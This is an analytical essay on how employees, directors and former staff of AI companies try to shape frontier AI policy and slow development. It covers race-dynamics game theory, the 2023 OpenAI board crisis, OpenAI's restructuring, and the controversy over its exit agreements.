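# How people inside AI companies try to influence frontier AI policy, and how far they can slow development

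## Who AI insiders are, what they can do, and what pushes the other way

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building their successors. Only a few companies do that work, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States. An insider is a current or former employee, executive or board member of one of these companies. Since 2018, insiders have tried to change how fast the companies build, for which customers, and under what rules. Some have voted out a chief executive, and others have leaked documents, lobbied legislatures, signed letters or quit. Many now call their aim pacing, which means deliberately controlling how fast more capable AI arrives, and may include slowing it without halting it.

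Much of the urgency comes from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which may speed up progress. In the June 2026 Anthropic essay *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported that the company's model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code added to its codebase. They added that people still chose the research problems, and that a system able to design its own successor unaided did not yet exist and might never. If one does appear, a company a few months ahead could widen its lead, so any company that paused would fall further behind.

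What insiders can do depends on their jobs. Researchers see test results and unreleased models before the public does, but they control little beyond their own labour. Policy and lobbying staff know which clauses of a bill their employer wants to remove, but they cannot stop a training run. Executives set budgets, hiring and release dates, so a chief executive can order a delay. Directors can dismiss the chief executive, though they rely on management for most of their information about the company.

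According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), one special share gives Anthropic's seven co-founders 50.1% of the vote, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees have special votes for this, roughly in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity.

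| Route | Who can take it | What it can change directly | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal control | Directors, executives, controlling founders | Training dates, releases, who runs the company | Reaches one company |
| Internal objection | Any employee | A decision, if a superior agrees | Superiors can ignore it |
| Whistleblowing to authorities | Anyone with evidence | An official inquiry | Many dangers break no law |
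| The press | Anyone with a story | Public and political attention | Confidentiality agreements, loss of the job |
| Open letters | Many staff together | What leaders feel able to say | Signatures bind nobody |
| Resignation | Any insider | The company loses one person's work | The company can hire again |
| Founding an organisation | Leavers with money or a reputation | A new laboratory, institute or campaign | A new laboratory may join the race |
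| Lobbying and political money | Companies, rich individuals, organised staff | The text and fate of bills | Opponents may spend more |

The usual terms for these choices come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with a firm, an organisation or a state can leave it (exit) or try to change it by complaining, protesting or appealing to a higher authority (voice). A credible threat to leave gives a complaint weight, but the people who care most about quality are often the first to go, and the organisation then loses its best critics.

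Hirschman also saw that people cannot always escape a harm by leaving the organization that causes it. A customer can escape a bad brand of car by giving it up, but an official who resigns over a war still lives in the country that is fighting it. Hirschman thought the real choice for such people was between voice from inside the organization and voice from outside it, and he puzzled over how few members of the Johnson administration resigned in protest at the Vietnam War. A researcher who believes that AI endangers everyone is in the official's position, since leaving the company does not make the researcher any safer.

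### Three things that "slowing down" can mean

An insider who asks for AI to slow down may want one company to delay training or releasing its next model. Another may want the whole frontier to slow, so that every company reaches a given level of capability later than it otherwise would. A third may want a law that lets a public body order a delay, whether or not it ever does.

Delaying one company does not necessarily delay the frontier, which is set by the most advanced company. Suppose, hypothetically, that company A would reach some capability on 1 March and company B on 1 April. If A waits two weeks, the world gets that capability two weeks later. If A waits six months, the world gets it only one month later, because B reaches it on 1 April. If only B waits, the world still gets it on 1 March. As long as B's pace doesn't change, A can delay the frontier by at most the length of its lead.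 But B might slow down because it faces less pressure from A, or speed up because it has a chance to take the lead.

Favaro and Clark drew the same conclusion about their own employer, Anthropic. They wrote that one laboratory could pause immediately, but that this "would change who the front-runner is" and accomplish much less than a joint pause. Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in believing this. The argument is still sound but incomplete, because it leaves out a benefit of pausing alone. A company that pauses can use the time to make its own model safer, which is especially useful for the leader because nobody has encountered its model's dangers before.

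A legal power to delay can bind every company in a country at once, which no chief executive can do, but it doesn't apply abroad and the government may not use it.

### Money

Anthropic's accounts show what a company risks financially by pausing development. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, according to The Tech Portal. It has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year. Mowshowitz, citing press reports on the filing, notes that Anthropic cannot cancel most of its cloud contracts. A pause would therefore stop revenue growth while the company still had to pay its bills. Anthropic could afford a short pause, because it held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and raised another $81.3 billion in its stock-market listing on 19 November. It could not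 afford a pause of years unless suppliers agreed to renegotiate.

Anthropic's listing has not handed control to impatient investors. Ordinary shareholders have no say in how the company is run, and the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) centres on that complaint. Market pressure works through the share price, which determines how cheaply the company can raise more money and how much its offers of shares are worth to recruits. On the day of the listing, chief executive Dario Amodei promised to pace training and deployment for as long as safety required and to bend to neither "business or political pressure", as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Mowshowitz, however, reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not pace the frontier alone, that its core business plan is recursive self-improvement,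 and that it expects to lose to rivals if it fails to get there. The two positions are compatible if Amodei's promise covers only the safety of Anthropic's own models, which would make it narrower than it sounds.

A politician who orders a delay risks voters' savings as well as the money of one company's investors. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* puts the share of the American stock market tied to AI at roughly 40%.

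Staff also have a financial stake in their company. AI companies pay people partly in shares that vest, meaning that employees come to own them in instalments, usually over several years. Anyone who leaves early forfeits the rest. For example, a researcher promised $8 million in shares over four years who resigned after one would give up $6 million. Preston Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million*, reported an estimate of $232 billion in combined wealth for Anthropic's staff at the offer price, or about $44 million each. That wealth is unevenly spread. Estimates in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper* put more than half the staff above $10 million and about 600 people above $100 million. The same article quotes Andrew Benson, who said that very few employees had left and that they understood what leaving could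 cost them.

Former employees who still hold vested shares also lose money if a campaign to slow the company succeeds. Even staff who plan to give their wealth away have reason to want a high share price, because Anthropic matches some pledges of vested shares three to one for people who joined before 17 May 2024, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*.

But a windfall can also make employees more independent, because someone with a million dollars in the bank can afford to lose a job. Anthropic's non-founder employees could sell up to a tenth of their stock on the first day of trading, and another 35% becomes eligible for sale after the company reports its 2026 earnings. Anthropic's leaders seem to worry about the opposite effect. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* reports that interviewers ask candidates how they would feel if the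 company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock fell to zero. A candidate's answer is weak evidence, since the candidate gives up nothing by saying what the company wants to hear.

### Why two companies race when both would rather slow down

A company dislikes pausing because it would lose money, and it may refuse to pause because of its rivals even when its leaders think a general slowdown would be better for everyone, including themselves. Suppose two companies must each decide every quarter whether to slow down or race. The invented payoffs below combine profit, danger and the value of being ahead, and higher numbers are better.

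| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 1, B gets 8 |
| **A races** | A gets 8, B gets 1 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

A does better by racing whether B paces (8 against 6) or races (3 against 1), and the same is true for B. So both race and get 3 each, although both would prefer the 6 they would get by pacing together. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even when neither side is reckless or misinformed. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed a letter, first published in July 2026, accepting that competition keeps any laboratory from slowing down alone.

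Verification can change the result, but only if the contest lasts long enough for the honest company to respond. Suppose that after every quarter there is a nine-in-ten chance of another, so the contest lasts ten quarters on average. Two companies that pace throughout can expect 60 each, while a company that secretly races and is never caught can expect 80. If inspectors catch the cheating company after one quarter and its rival races from then on, the cheating company gets 8, then an expected 27, for a total of 35, which is less than the 60 it could expect if both companies paced.

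How quickly inspectors must catch a cheat depends on δ, the chance that the contest continues each quarter. If they take k quarters, the cheat's payoff averages 8 − 5δᵏ a quarter. Pacing survives if that average is no more than 6, which means δᵏ ≥ 0.4. If δ is 0.9, inspectors have up to eight quarters to catch the cheat.

That comfortable margin assumes that a cheat loses its advantage once caught. If the lead lasts, so that the cheat keeps earning 5 a quarter instead of 3, inspectors have only three quarters to catch it. If the lasting lead is worth 6 or more a quarter, catching the cheat after even one quarter is too late to deter it. Recursive self-improvement therefore threatens any agreement, because it is the most likely way for a short lead to become permanent. Antitrust law is another obstacle, since it may treat an agreement between competitors to slow down as collusion.

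Not everyone accepts that the situation is a prisoner's dilemma. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment while knowledge of safety advances at a fixed, slower rate. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits for good, so each has a selfish reason to hold back. Both firms race when the risk is low, and only holding back can last when it is high. At risk levels in between, either pattern can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

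In the model, two firms that start level with safety both do better by pacing together than by racing together once the effective yearly risk of disaster exceeds (1 − g)(α − β). Here α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and g is the speed of safety work as a fraction of the firms' top speed. With invented values, if full-speed progress by both firms raises profits by 10% a year (α − β) and safety moves half as fast, the threshold is 5% a year. The firms count only their own lost profits, so the public would want them to pace at a much lower risk. Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal models, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival notices.

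In a strict prisoner's dilemma, insiders who persuade a chief executive that AI is dangerous achieve little without enforcement. But persuasion might be enough in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, provided each side learns that the other has been persuaded.

A third possibility is that a company's leaders see no dilemma because they think the danger is small. In each round of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe players do better than two safe ones. Over a whole game, two safe players get 59 each, while two unsafe players each get 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. Safety is therefore the better joint choice only if the risk of disaster is above about 13% (9/68). Below that, the players would race even if they trusted each other completely.

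The pressure to race is stronger between countries, or at least governments believe it is. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models each country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its opponent's, and concludes that rivals will cut safety to the minimum they can get by with. But the formula has no term for disaster, so restraint can never benefit a country in this model. The model describes how a government behaves if it fears only losing to its rival. Axios reports that American companies and policymakers do fear that a slowdown at home would give China the lead in AI.

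Checking on a foreign rival is also harder than checking on a domestic one. Favaro and Clark wrote that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. They thought a credible pause would require leading laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with agreement on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. Enderle, an analyst quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), agreed about the difficulty but considered their essay mostly strategic marketing.

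### What a resignation removes

Resigning looks like the only way an ordinary researcher can directly remove resources from the AI race, but the company can hire a replacement. MacAskill (2013) gave this argument its academic form in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*. The standard illustration is a surgeon who performs a hundred life-saving operations. Most of those patients would have lived anyway, because another surgeon would have held the post. By the same reasoning, a person who takes a harmful job adds less harm than it seems.

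Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 equally productive researchers and one resigns. The company takes three months to fill the post, and the replacement does 80% as much work. Over the first year, the company loses 0.25 researcher-years to the vacancy and 0.15 to the replacement's lower output. The total of 0.4 researcher-years is 0.04% of the laboratory's work that year, or about three and a half hours of progress. If the company hired nobody, it would lose about nine hours. If the researcher joined a competitor, frontier development as a whole may not slow at all.

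The argument that companies will simply replace staff who leave has limits. Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown* points out that many firms hire every qualified person they can find rather than filling a fixed number of posts, so a leaver's place in effect stays empty. Anthropic looks more like one of these firms than like an employer with fixed posts, since it has more than 600 open roles and its prospectus describes the competition for staff as exceptionally intense. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) objects more generally that replacement shows only that a person's effect is smaller than it appears, which is far from showing that it is zero. Researchers also differ in productivity, and losing a chief scientist or a whole team could delay a company by months.

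If a researcher who worried about safety resigns and the replacement doesn't share that worry, the company loses an internal critic as well as a few hours of progress, which is the problem Hirschman described. For most researchers, then, any effect of resigning has to come from what they say when they leave and who listens.

The same four questions apply to actions as different as a board vote and an open letter. What did the insiders ask for? What did they lose in money, work or standing? What did a company or legislature change afterwards, and would it have done so anyway? Did the effort delay one company's next model, the frontier, or nothing? The last question is usually the hardest to answer because companies rarely publish the schedule they would otherwise have kept.

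## OpenAI's board and former staff against the company, 2023 to 2026

On 17 November 2023 the directors of OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within five days. They could dismiss him because of OpenAI's unusual legal form. It began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches or surpasses people at most mental work) benefits all of humanity. In 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investment to pay for computing. Microsoft put in $13 billion over three rounds, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026). In return it got a licence to OpenAI's technology, a share of the profits and a say in major decisions that affected its commercial use. It did not get control of the nonprofit's board, which OpenAI (2023) described as the governing body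 for all the organisation's activities.

A nonprofit has no owners, so no shareholder can outvote its directors. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that such a board may properly fire a chief executive who is not advancing the mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Tasha McCauley, who joined OpenAI's board in 2018, had expected the nonprofit structure to withstand pressure from investors. She added that it worked only if management kept the board informed.

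Much of the evidence about the crisis comes from sworn testimony in Elon Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and later started a competitor, xAI. His lawyers chose many of the witnesses and paid Schizer, so the testimony tends to be critical of Altman. But OpenAI's lawyers questioned the most important witness, Ilya Sutskever, at length.

### Five days in November

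Sutskever, a co-founder and then chief scientist, had considered removing Altman for at least a year. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he waited until several directors had left and Altman's friends no longer had a clear majority. The board then had six members: Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman, Sutskever, and three independent directors, McCauley, Helen Toner and Adam D'Angelo. Sutskever's vote could therefore give the independent directors a majority of four to two.

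The independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo as a disappearing email. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions. He opened the memo by accusing Altman of persistent lying and of setting executives against one another. Most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

On Friday 17 November the four directors voted unanimously to dismiss Altman and told him by video call. They said publicly that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for them to do their job, as TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal* reported. They gave no examples. Murati became interim chief executive. The directors also removed Brockman from the board, and he quit the company that afternoon.

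According to Sutskever, executives then told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would contradict its mission. Toner replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. Over the same weekend, the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever opposed it and recalled that the other directors were much more supportive. The talks ended almost immediately because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

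On Sunday the board replaced Murati, who was trying to bring Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any employees who wanted to follow them. On Monday staff published a letter threatening to take the Microsoft jobs unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. They wrote that the board's handling of the dismissal had "jeopardized all of this work and undermined our mission and company" (quoted in The Verge, 2026). More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, consistent with the 95% reported in Particle.news' *Nadella Backs OpenAI’s Profit Pivot as Sutskever Details Case Against Altman*. Murati's name came first. Sutskever also signed, and said publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal (Hetzner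 and Ivanova, 2023, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*).

On Tuesday the board agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats, and D'Angelo stayed. *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that Altman's conditions had included the old board leaving and a new board that Nadella approved of.

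The directors kept their legal power throughout those five days. Four remained after the board removed Altman and Brockman, and when Sutskever changed sides, the other three still had a majority and could lawfully have refused to reinstate anyone.

### Why the board gave way

The directors explained the dismissal badly. Nadella testified that their reasons lacked detail and called their conduct "amateur city", according to People Matters' *Nadella defends Microsoft OpenAI partnership in Musk v Altman courtroom showdown*. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, said the board had rushed because it was inexperienced. He had relied on Murati for several of the memo's accusations and never contacted the other people involved because it "didn't occur" to him.

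The directors' worst failure was not winning Murati's support. She had supplied most of the evidence against Altman and could have vouched for it to the staff. Instead she campaigned for his return and later testified that the directors' process was neither transparent nor trustworthy, according to The Verge's live coverage (Robertson, Lopatto and Field 2026). Toner gave a less flattering account of Murati, testifying that she wanted the board to "legitimize" its decision and did not seem to understand how much depended on her support. Both accounts suggest that the board acted before it had secured the support of its most important ally.

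Loyalty to Altman is harder to judge. Sutskever had expected employees not to feel strongly either way. McCauley said the directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and describing an "evil coup". Murati testified that staff organised the letter themselves, without Microsoft, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Trial*. But signing the letter did not require much trust in Altman. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and both said they had feared the company would fall apart. Murati, who signed first, testified that Altman was not always truthful and had undermined her. The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that Sutskever still called Altman's conduct "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI, in 2026.

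Employees also had money at stake. When the board dismissed Altman, OpenAI was arranging for staff to sell shares to investors led by Thrive Capital at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. The journalist Casey Newton argued in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* that most employees preferred a conventional start-up, partly because it would make their equity worth millions of dollars. Sutskever testified that he had not worried about losing his own equity, but he had an interest in saying this, since his stake was worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

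Employees' shareholdings help explain why they wanted the board to give in, but they are a weaker explanation for a willingness to leave. Anyone who moved to Microsoft would have helped wreck the company whose shares they hoped to sell. Staff stood to gain most financially if the threat worked without anyone leaving. Nobody knows how many of the signatories would have left.

Microsoft's offer made the threat much more believable, because it removed the usual risk of quitting. Nadella denied demanding Altman's return, although McCauley testified that Nadella seemed to want the old leadership back. He had an obvious reason to want this, as he told the court he had feared that employees would leave en masse, which would have been bad for OpenAI and Microsoft, according to The American Bazaar.

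The offer also weakened Toner's argument. OpenAI's mission doesn't require the company to survive, so directors could in principle prefer its collapse to reckless development. But Microsoft already held a licence to OpenAI's technology and supplied its computers. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, they could have continued much the same work with no nonprofit board above them. If the directors had held out, they might have lost their authority over the research without stopping it.

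The board probably lost the support of Murati and Sutskever, and with it any chance of dividing the staff, because it communicated poorly. Once nearly everyone had signed the letter, even a board with a better explanation would have had to persuade employees who stood to gain from the share sale and had a standing job offer. A more experienced board might have won over enough executives beforehand to survive, but its legal powers would not have been enough without their support.

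### How far the dismissal was about safety

The directors wanted to replace the chief executive because they did not believe what he told them. They did not ask OpenAI to delay a model or slow its research. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman — Day 7* reported that Toner's grounds included a lack of honesty and resistance to the board's oversight. McCauley gave similar grounds and added complaints from senior staff.

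Some of the alleged dishonesty did concern safety. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a Deployment Safety Board to review risky models before release. Toner testified that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023 without that review, and that Altman told the directors the model didn't need one. Murati testified that Altman had falsely claimed lawyers had cleared a model to skip the safety board's review. Toner also said she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter, which she took as a sign that Altman had little interest in helping directors oversee the company.

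Sutskever's deposition weakens his version of the GPT-4 Turbo allegation. He had taken the story from Murati without asking Jason Kwon, the senior lawyer involved. He testified that he did not know whether the model had gone through review or whether Altman had wanted it to. The memo therefore gave the directors no independent confirmation of the allegation, though the deposition does not refute Murati or Toner. Altman testified that he had not tried to deceive the board and that he regretted "misunderstandings".

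There was also an ordinary power struggle. In October 2023 Toner co-wrote a paper on AI safety that mentioned criticism of OpenAI's products. Altman complained to her about it while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Sutskever thought it was close to obviously inappropriate for a director to publish such a paper, and he discussed with Altman whether Toner should leave the board. At one point Sutskever supported removing her, only weeks before he and Toner voted to remove Altman.

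After Altman's return, OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate his dismissal. In its March 2024 summary, the company attributed it to a breakdown of trust and denied that concern about product safety or the pace of development had caused it. OpenAI did not publish the full report. Shivon Zilis, a former director close to Musk, testified that she was troubled by how little the public had learned from the investigation.

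The distinction between safety and trust is less sharp than OpenAI's summary implies. Directors who depend on management for information can oversee safety only if management tells them the truth, so the dismissal was indirectly about safety. It was not an attempt to slow development, and nothing in the testimony suggests that it delayed a model by more than the few days of disruption. The merger with Anthropic might have made a larger difference by putting two competing laboratories under one leadership, but it too would have failed if OpenAI's researchers had moved to Microsoft.

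The defeat left the board's critics with less influence. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for AGI, testified that the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience of safety. Sutskever left in May 2024, and OpenAI soon disbanded the Superalignment team, which had researched how to control extremely powerful AI. Later that year it dissolved Campbell's team too, and she left. The company might have made those cuts anyway as it became more commercial.

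### Former staff and the attorneys general

In 2024 OpenAI proposed to change the structure that had allowed the dismissal, so that the nonprofit would no longer oversee the for-profit business. On 11 April 2025 twelve former employees, represented by the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, asked the judge in Musk's case for permission to file a brief against the plan (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*). They wanted the nonprofit to keep its controlling stake, and argued that agreeing to give up control would "fundamentally violate its mission" (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight*).

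The judge refused to accept the brief in which former OpenAI employees shared what they knew from working at the company. In the order quoted in *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied*, she wrote that the brief made factual claims and did not help with the legal questions then before her.

Less than two weeks after the filing, former employees joined Lessig, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and others in publishing an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, which Fortune covered. The letter urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the conversion. These officials had a power that the former employees lacked. Delaware law, for example, makes the state's attorney general the representative of the beneficiaries of OpenAI's charity, because they are all of humanity and cannot go to court themselves.

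In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits the change to pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta. The letter may have strengthened Jennings's position, and the timing fits, but she had opened her review in October 2024, six months before the former employees went to court. Musk's lawsuit was another source of pressure, and no public evidence shows how much each contributed.

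OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Jennings agreed not to object in exchange for commitments from OpenAI. The most important ones appear below, with their limits.

| Commitment | What it makes possible | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them | Replacing the company's whole board | Most of the same people may sit on both boards |
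| On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission | Turning down profit without failing in a duty to shareholders | Directors must first agree that a decision concerns safety |
| The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a release, even if the model meets the company's risk thresholds | Keeping a finished model from the public | The published terms do not mention halting training |
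| The committee's chair sits outside the company's board but may attend all its meetings | An informed view from someone without a seat there | The chair still depends on what management tells the board |
| OpenAI gives the attorney general advance notice of major changes in governance | Time for the state to object | Notice alone does not block a change |

The second and third commitments are improvements on 2023. Dismissing a chief executive threatens everybody's job and shares, whereas a committee that holds back one model leaves the company's leadership in place and gives staff much less reason to revolt. Access to information remains a weakness, since McCauley and Toner had also been entitled to oversee OpenAI and still felt they did not know what was going on.

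The nonprofit kept formal control but held only about 26% of the new company, compared with Microsoft's 27%, according to Luciano-Adams. The restructuring removed the cap on Microsoft's returns and gave it rights to technology developed after AGI, which its first agreements had excluded. Schizer testified that the nonprofit had given up significant value without properly assessing what it got in return, though his answer relied on facts that Musk's lawyers asked him to assume. When OpenAI's lawyer pointed out that the nonprofit's stake was worth about $200 billion and asked what part of its mission it could not afford, Schizer replied that it could have had more.

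Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control of the business "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on it (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Altman's dismissal, the obvious counterexample, supports his complaint more than it weakens it, because the board reversed the decision within days.

### A verdict on timing

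Musk's case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026 and ended on 18 May. According to Michigan Public (2026), a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) notes that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission. Musk promised to appeal. Three weeks of testimony had given the public its fullest account of the 2023 crisis, but the court did not decide what a nonprofit board must do when commercial pressure conflicts with its mission.

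Altman had said on a 2024 podcast, which Musk's lawyer played in court, that the board had the legal ability to dismiss him but "in practice it didn't quite work". He called that a failure of governance. The dismissal failed because the directors needed the cooperation of the people they were overruling, and they could not make researchers stay or stop Microsoft from hiring them.

The attorneys general did better in 2025 than the old board had because OpenAI could not safely restructure over their objection, whereas the staff and Microsoft could carry on building AI without the board. Formal control may therefore work better for blocking a step the company wants to take than for ordering its staff to do something. The safety committee has this kind of power over releases, but its members would still face opposition from the same staff and investors if they blocked a model the company's revenue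 depended on.

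## OpenAI's exit agreements and the call for a right to warn

Several people who had worked on safety left OpenAI in the months after Altman's return, and hardly any explained why in public. Jan Leike, who had led the Superalignment team with Sutskever, at first announced his departure in May 2024 with only the words "I resigned". This general silence was partly due to a contract that OpenAI gave departing employees.

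The contract included a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids someone to criticise a company, even using public facts. Technology workers commonly sign a narrower confidentiality agreement, which forbids them to reveal a company's non-public information. Kelsey Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, reported for Vox that OpenAI's ban on criticism lasted for life, and that even acknowledging the agreement broke it. Former employees who refused to sign, or who signed and then spoke out, could lose all their vested equity, often worth millions of dollars.

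OpenAI had asked departing employees for non-disparagement promises since at least 2017 and had threatened their equity since 2019. Secrecy kept the arrangement going, because people who signed could not warn the colleagues who left after them. Outsiders could easily mistake their silence for contentment. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024) estimated that more than 500 people might have signed. Its list included people who had gone on to test AI or advise on it for the American and British governments, though some of the people first named replied that they had never signed.

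OpenAI's rules gave departing employees 60 days to sign their exit agreements. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the agreements expired after seven days, and OpenAI resisted requests for another week or two. A representative told one of these employees that refusing to sign "could impact your equity" and that the company was "just doing things by the book". After another former employee refused to sign and found a lawyer, OpenAI instead threatened to exclude him from future tender offers unless he signed.

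In a tender offer, a private company lets staff sell shares to investors. OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so a former employee excluded from every tender offer would still own their shares but be unable to sell them. Altman could therefore correctly say that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, even though people who refused to sign risked being unable to sell theirs.

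It is less clear how much criticism the contract prevented. One former employee, who later worked at the AI testing organisation METR, replied to Scholl's post that fear of a financial penalty had never affected their decisions about speaking. They considered confidentiality agreements a bigger restraint, along with the companies' informal power over research collaborations and former colleagues' careers. This is one person's experience, and people who were afraid are less likely to say so on a public forum. But the legal point is sound, because confidentiality already covers anything an employee learned inside the company. A non-disparagement clause adds only a ban on criticism drawn from public information.

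### Kokotajlo's refusal and the leaked documents

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance and safety at OpenAI for two years, mostly on forecasting. He announced his resignation in April 2024 and refused to sign the exit contract because he wanted to be able to criticise the company later. In May he wrote on the forum LessWrong that the equity he was giving up was probably about 85% of his family's net worth. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, cites press estimates that valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined.

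Piper's first article appeared on 17 May, and OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The next day Altman apologised for the equity provision, said he had not known about it, and promised that nobody would lose vested equity for refusing to sign. Vox published the documents on 22 May. On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so, and it promised to drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers, as NBC Los Angeles reported. The promise on equity covered people who had refused to sign, so Kokotajlo apparently kept his, but he could not have known that he would when he turned the contract down.

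The episode shows how the press route works. A reporter who wants to print something a company will deny needs either a witness willing to be named or a document that proves the point, and Piper had both. Kokotajlo could confirm publicly what he had lost by refusing to sign, because he had never promised secrecy. Other former employees gave her hundreds of pages of documents but stayed anonymous, since talking put their own equity at risk. She then asked four specialists in employment and labour law whether the terms were normal. One of them, Chambord Benton-Hayes, called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual", which contradicted the claim that OpenAI was following normal practice.

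The documents mattered most after Altman's apology, because without them the public would have had only his word against that of some unhappy former staff. Piper had found Altman's signature three times on incorporation papers from April 2023 that gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel former employees' equity or block its sale. Jason Kwon, by then chief strategy officer, had signed a separation letter containing the 60-day threat. Signatures do not prove that a busy executive read every clause, but they make ignorance a weak defence. OpenAI did not directly answer when Vox asked how the clauses had got there without Altman's knowledge.

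Leike's criticism that same week shows that a company can withstand an opinion much more easily than a claim that documents can confirm. He wrote that OpenAI's "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He was about as well placed to judge as anyone, yet Altman and Brockman could answer with a general statement about what the company had done to raise awareness of AI's risks.

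OpenAI's exit agreements were easier to disclose and understand than the evidence behind most complaints about AI danger. They contained no technical secrets, and an employment lawyer could quickly see what was wrong with them. Evidence that a model is dangerous usually consists of internal test results, which staff cannot release without breaching confidentiality and which a reporter may struggle to interpret.

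OpenAI also gave up little by granting the demand. By its own account it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, so dropping the threat lost it no money. The threat may also have been hard to enforce, since the former employee who later worked at METR had received legal advice that the whole agreement was probably unenforceable. Keeping the threat would have done OpenAI more harm, because its staff often received most of their expected pay in equity and had just learned that the company claimed the power to take it back. Employees' financial interests, which had helped to defeat the board in November 2023, favoured the company's critics six months later. The concession did not delay any model, and OpenAI kept its confidentiality agreements.

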